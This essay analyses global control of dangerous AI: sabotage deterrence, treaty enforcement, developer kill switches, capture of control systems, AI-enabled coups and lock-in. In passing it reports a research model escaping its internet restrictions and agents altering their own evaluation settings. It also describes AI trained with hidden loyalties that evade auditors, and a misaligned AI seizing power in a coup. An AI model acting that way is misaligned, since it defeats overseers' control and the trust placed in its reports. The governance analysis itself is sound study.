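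In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so the sensible course is to make the standoff more stable. Wildeford is much less hopeful in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. MAIM probably would make a superpower hesitate before openly bidding for dominance, but it seems a poor basis for a system that also has to stop small, secret projects.

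### Force under a treaty

Scher and colleagues also rely on the threat of force, but their treaty would define more clearly what could trigger it, such as training above the limit or hiding a cluster of chips. The executive council could order extra monitoring, make a violator give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and airstrikes. Except in an emergency, states would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

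The draft requires credible evidence and allows only necessary and proportionate action against AI development. A state could not use such action to change a government or annex territory. It would have to publish what it was attacking, why, and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterward. Scher and colleagues justify the right to act early as self-defense. The precedent is discouraging, since Israel also claimed self-defense after bombing Osirak and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

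The draft requires the council's consensus to inspect a suspected site but lets a member take Protective Actions without asking the council, which looks like a mistake. A state whose rival had blocked an inspection might find it easier to attack the site than to inspect it. Making inspections easier to approve would reduce this temptation. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe in the case that matters most, a strike by the United States or China on the other's territory.

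Members could leave on 12 months' notice, but they would first have to remove or disable their large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and others could still act against them afterward. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or keeping important data centers in third countries. The strongest option is to destroy all AI chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would also lose the harmless uses of AI. Scher and colleagues think good monitoring makes this unnecessary. Relying on monitoring instead is reasonable for declared sites, but it leaves very little time to deal with a hidden one.

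### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

A developer can stop its own AI far faster than one state can stop another's. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name, announced in November 2026, that tracks the work the company's models do in research and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must check with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. The delay arises because that software briefly stores recent responses. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the models stop if Control Room itself fails.

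The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to detect the problem or decide what to do. In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI got around its internet restrictions. A monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes after that, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether it should have stopped. A faster switch would have made little difference while nobody had given the order to stop. A treaty could reduce this confusion by settling in advance which alerts should stop a run.

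Control Room is good evidence that a cooperative site can be stopped almost instantly. It provides little evidence about stopping an uncooperative state, because it works only on software designed to check for permission. OpenAI owns the computers, installed the checks and wants them to work. A government running a covert project would leave out the checks, and outsiders could not send a stop order to a cluster they had not found. In the earlier example, cutting the final shutdown from two days to 35 seconds would leave 14 days for detection instead of 12 and raise the chance of finding the cluster in time from 12 to 14 percent.

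Chips that stopped working without regular approval from several governments would extend the same principle to states that don't want to cooperate. Scher and colleagues suggest this kind of lock as an option for new chips, once engineers can make it secure enough. The millions of chips already in use would still run without approval.

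## Preventing abuse of the control system

A mechanism that let a few governments switch off any AI chip in the world could stop a covert training run, but it would also give whoever controlled it power over every hospital, bank and army that relied on AI. Other parts of a global control system have the same drawback. For example, a government could use cameras meant for finding plotters to find dissidents. Designers therefore have to ask who might capture the system (turn it to their own purposes) and whether anyone could regain control of it.

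### Who could capture it

A control system's operators have the easiest access to it. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported twelve cases in ten years in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance tools, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. Misuse on this scale harms individuals but does not threaten a government. A more worrying example is J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years and kept files on politicians' private lives. President Nixon wanted to remove him but never did, and Hoover died in office in 1972.

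A member state could secretly control equipment that the other members rely on. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence jointly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. They rigged the machines so they could read the messages. The CIA kept its stake until 2018, and journalists documented the operation in 2020.

A faction inside a government might also seize the controls. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev, and Bostrom notes that the plotters at one point held all three briefcases used to authorize a nuclear launch. The coup collapsed within three days, largely because troops would not attack the Russian parliament. Finally, an AI that ran the system could take it over, much as OpenAI's agents changed their own evaluation settings in July 2026.

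### Coups that need fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove the obstacle that stopped the Soviet plotters. Even dictators now depend on other people to keep them in power, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could replace many of these people.

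Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent. If a single AI system directs all 20 units, the plotters need control of only that system.

Plotters could get that loyalty openly, by building an AI workforce that obeys one leader, or secretly, by training AI systems to have a loyalty that inspectors would find hard to detect. They might also be the only people with access to the most capable models. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

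Some forms of global control would make exclusive access more likely. For example, a faction that captured Miotti's proposed MAGIC consortium would face no rival with comparable AI. But a reader of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a misaligned AI could keep the power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI during the takeover, when they could not easily use other people to restrain it.

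### Why the result could be permanent

In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan tries to explain why past tyrannies ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because the leaders after Stalin and Mao were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thinks this was probably because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He finds that misery did not bring the regimes down, since Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their people starved, and both ruled until they died.

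A regime could keep its future leaders from comparing it with freer countries by isolating itself, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually be at their mercy. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its leaders would have no freer country to envy and it could stagnate without any rival overtaking it.

Caplan thinks that better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but probably would not make it last longer, because the real threat to it is hidden skeptics within the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans that could expose these skeptics, genetic selection for docility, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. AI may have narrowed the difference between surveillance and brain scans since 2008, because software that reads everything an official writes might detect doubts that human informers would miss.

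Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate rises to 25 percent if the number of independent countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 percent if the number does not fall. He admits that these figures involve guesswork, and they rest on little historical evidence, since he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. Still, the 250-fold difference indicates how much protection he thinks independent countries provide.

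Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, explain how AI could keep a regime's goals from changing when its leaders do. Suppose a regime changes leaders every 20 years and each new leader has a 90 percent chance of keeping its goals. The goals then have only about a 0.5 percent chance of surviving 50 successions, or a thousand years. An AI-run regime could instead store a detailed record of its goals, perhaps as a simulated mind that could answer questions about them. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to give binding rulings on the US Constitution. The regime could keep many digital copies of this record, compare them to correct errors, and restore any AI enforcer whose goals began to drift. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* concludes that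 such an institution could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military power backed it at the start.

This argument assumes that developers can make an AI keep the goals they give it, which they cannot yet do reliably. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. If each of these four steps had a one-in-five chance of success, the regime would have about a one-in-600 chance of completing them all. But a worldwide control system might already have completed the first two, which would give whoever captured it a one-in-25 chance of completing the rest.

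### Building the system but leaving it switched off

Bostrom acknowledges many of these dangers. An intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its views, and people with unpopular beliefs could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous. A global authority could suppress useful competition between states. It might also become sluggish, drift from the public interest, and seem illegitimate because it was remote from the people it governed.

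Bostrom suggests building the capacity for intensive surveillance in advance, because there may be no time to build it later, but using only a small part of it until a dangerous technology appears. He concedes that even an idle system could make oppression more likely, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He cites the example of compulsory cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, then abuse the system during a panic or after a change of government.

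Well-meant records can outlast the government that made them. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept an unusually complete population register, which included religion. After invading in 1940, the Germans used it to find Jews. About 75 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, compared with about 25 percent in France. Historians also give other reasons for the difference, including the form of the occupation. But the Dutch resistance thought the register dangerous enough to attack the Amsterdam records office in 1943.

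Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to approve the system's use before it operates, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. The second reply is persuasive if such a crisis is likely, but if none comes, the world will have taken the risk for nothing. If a standby system had a 0.1 percent chance of being seized each year, it would have almost a 10 percent chance of being seized within a century.

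Storing the cameras in warehouses in several countries would make a sudden seizure harder, because plotters would need months to install them. But the authorities would need months too, and Bostrom's plan is meant for emergencies that leave only hours or days. The objection therefore holds against a standby Panopticon, at least until someone shows that its safeguards would survive a change of government. It is much weaker against narrow standby powers, such as the authority to stop all DNA synthesis for a month, because a dictator would gain little from them compared with a camera in every home.

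### When fear justifies the response

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that efforts to prevent a catastrophe can cause great harm, a danger they call "response risk". Governments often exploit emergencies to gain power and escape scrutiny, a habit they name the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the Cold War, fear of a sudden attack helped justify letting the president alone order a nuclear strike. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for severity. This is weaker evidence, because governments that expect to cope badly may use more powers.

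They object that Bostrom's surveillance proposal could give aspiring autocrats a reason to subvert democratic institutions. They add that military establishments, large technology firms and powerful states create most of the dangerous technologies and also run much of the surveillance. The system would therefore leave the most dangerous actors in charge of watching everyone else.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that his claim is conditional and that he leaves others to judge whether surveillance is justified overall. A critic in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* says the essay exaggerates Bostrom's recommendations. Its author replies that, even if the condition were true, surveillance would help only if governments used it to stop a pandemic and did no greater harm with it afterward.

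The reply is fair to what Bostrom wrote, but it does not fully answer Cremer and Kemp, who worry about what readers will do with his paper. The paper opens with a box of policy implications, and a minister could act on the box without reading the qualifications. A law could make the condition harder to ignore by specifying what evidence must exist before anyone may use the emergency powers.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to consider such policies, because they expect ordinary people to reject extreme measures. Bostrom expects a frightened public to demand them. The US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, which supports Bostrom's prediction, but the senators were voting in a crisis, and a citizens' assembly would have time to deliberate. Both predictions could be right if people reject extreme measures until an emergency frightens them, so an assembly would be most useful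 before one.

### What the safeguards stop and what they cost

A narrow mandate limits the system to a few acts that nearly everyone condemns, which makes it harder for officials to extend it to ordinary crime or political opponents. The Patriot Act shows how far a power can spread without one. It authorized searches that the owner learns about only later. In 2013 American investigators made 11,129 requests for such searches or for extensions, of which only 51 concerned terrorism and most concerned drugs. But new dangers may fall outside a narrow mandate. Scher and colleagues would restrict only research that advances AI toward superintelligence or weakens verification, but expect that these restrictions may have to expand. If every expansion needs a treaty amendment, violators may have years to exploit the gap.

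Divided authority requires several people or governments to approve an action. Suppose seven officials hold keys to an emergency power, and each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a 10 percent chance of refusing or being unreachable in a real emergency. The results below assume that their failings are independent.

| Keys required | Chance that enough holders are corrupt to misuse the power | Chance of failing to act in a real emergency |
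|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | Below 0.001% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | Below 0.001% | 52% |

Five keys seem reasonable for declaring an emergency. But a failure rate of 2.6 percent is far too high for a system that has to stop 99.99 percent of attempts, so routine decisions, such as refusing a DNA order, should not need a vote. The keyholders should also answer to different governments, because the Soviet plotters got all the briefcases even though they were divided among three holders. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. This makes it harder to control every system through one secret loyalty, but it costs more and gives more companies inside knowledge.

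Monitoring that reveals only violations protects people who have done nothing wrong. SecureDNA, the free screening system that issues signed receipts, already works roughly this way. The DNA supplier's computer cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, encrypts them and sends them out. Several servers, each holding only part of a secret key, transform the pieces so that another server can compare them with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences. This keeps the contents of harmless orders hidden from the screeners without giving the supplier a readable list of dangerous sequences. The developers tested the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China.

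However, outsiders cannot see what somebody has added to a secret list. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to compare users' photos with an encrypted list of known child abuse images. Critics objected that governments could force the company to add political material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. The method also requires a precise description of the violation. It works much better for a known virus than for "suspicious behavior", so it would do little to make the High-tech Panopticon safer.

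Outside auditors can find errors and abuses that insiders miss or hide. In 2020 the US Justice Department's inspector general checked 25 FBI applications for secret surveillance and found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in every one. The department later judged nearly all of the errors minor. But auditors need wide access, so they can leak secrets or take control of the system themselves. Secret loyalties in an AI are especially hard to audit for, because a developer could train the AI to reveal its loyalty only after a signal that the auditors do not know.

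Expiry dates force governments to justify a power again. Politicians may defeat this safeguard by renewing powers out of habit. Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005 but made 14 of them permanent. A failed renewal is just as serious for a system that has to last. If each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing, the system has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten renewals, and a patient violator could wait for it to lapse. An expiry date in a law also would not stop someone who has already taken over. Equipment that stopped working unless several governments renewed its keys would be harder to abuse, but a diplomatic quarrel could shut it down.

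A right to leave preserves the freer countries that Caplan thinks keep tyranny from lasting. It is also the hardest safeguard to reconcile with global control, because a country that leaves could become a haven for prohibited work. As a compromise, the other states could let a country leave every shared institution but require it to accept inspections for the one danger that threatens everyone. Countries could then still differ in their politics and economies, which is the independence that matters in Caplan's argument. But somebody would need the power to enforce the inspections, and others could still try to capture that power.

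### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Let x be the amount by which control cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe, and y the yearly chance of irreversible tyranny that it adds. Let b be the badness of that tyranny relative to the catastrophe, so that b = 2 means twice as bad. If we ignore the system's other costs and benefits, it is worth having, as long as the yearly risks are small, when

x > b·y

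| Added yearly chance of tyranny (y) | Cut in catastrophe risk needed if b = 0.5 | If b = 1 | If b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 0.03% | 0.015% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |

Suppose control lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.05 percent and adds a 0.05 percent yearly risk of tyranny. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe falls from 18 percent to about 5 percent, and the chance of tyranny rises from zero to about 5 percent. Control is worth having unless tyranny is nearly three times as bad as catastrophe.

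Permanent tyranny might well be worse than the catastrophes the control system is meant to prevent. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction. Survivors might recover from many of the catastrophes that Bostrom counts as devastation, but irreversible tyranny by definition allows no recovery. But a repressive world state that left most people with tolerable lives would be better than extinction.

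Caplan's 25 percent chance of tyranny over a thousand years is about 0.03 percent a year, which is roughly y, the annual risk of tyranny, for a control system that becomes a world government. To estimate x, the annual reduction in extinction risk, suppose that a treaty halved the 10 percent risk of extinction from AI that many experts estimate, and that the danger was spread over 30 years. Then x would be about 0.17 percent, and the treaty would be worth having unless tyranny was nearly six times as bad as extinction.

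Caplan would use a much smaller x. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that none of the others was clearly more dangerous to an individual than air travel. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed, so he disagrees with supporters of global control mostly about the size of the catastrophe risk.

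The value of y could even be negative. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the current race creates more, because advanced AI could help a government with surveillance, propaganda and repression. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will begin within ten years at more than one in three, and predicts that many new ways of making power permanent would follow in quick succession. A treaty that halted AI might delay these as well as the catastrophe. This argument does not support worldwide AI surveillance, which would supply some of the tools a tyrant needs.

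Capture could also reduce x, because officials under a tyrant are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade in 1941.

None of these numbers is known even to within a factor of ten, so best guesses can mislead. If x lies anywhere between 0.001 and 1 percent, with each tenfold range equally likely, its median is about 0.03 percent but its average is 0.14 percent, because the few very high values raise the average. The same applies to y. The answer depends heavily on the weight a designer gives to the most dangerous technologies and the most dangerous regimes, for which there is the least evidence.

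The comparison is more useful for choosing safeguards. For the system with an x of 0.15 percent and a y of 0.05 percent, the net benefit, x − b·y, is 0.05 percentage points a year if tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe. A safeguard that halved y but let through enough violations to reduce x by a tenth would raise the net benefit to 0.085 points. An unrestricted right to leave might instead give plotters a haven and reduce x to almost nothing, in which case even a very small y would make the system not worth building.
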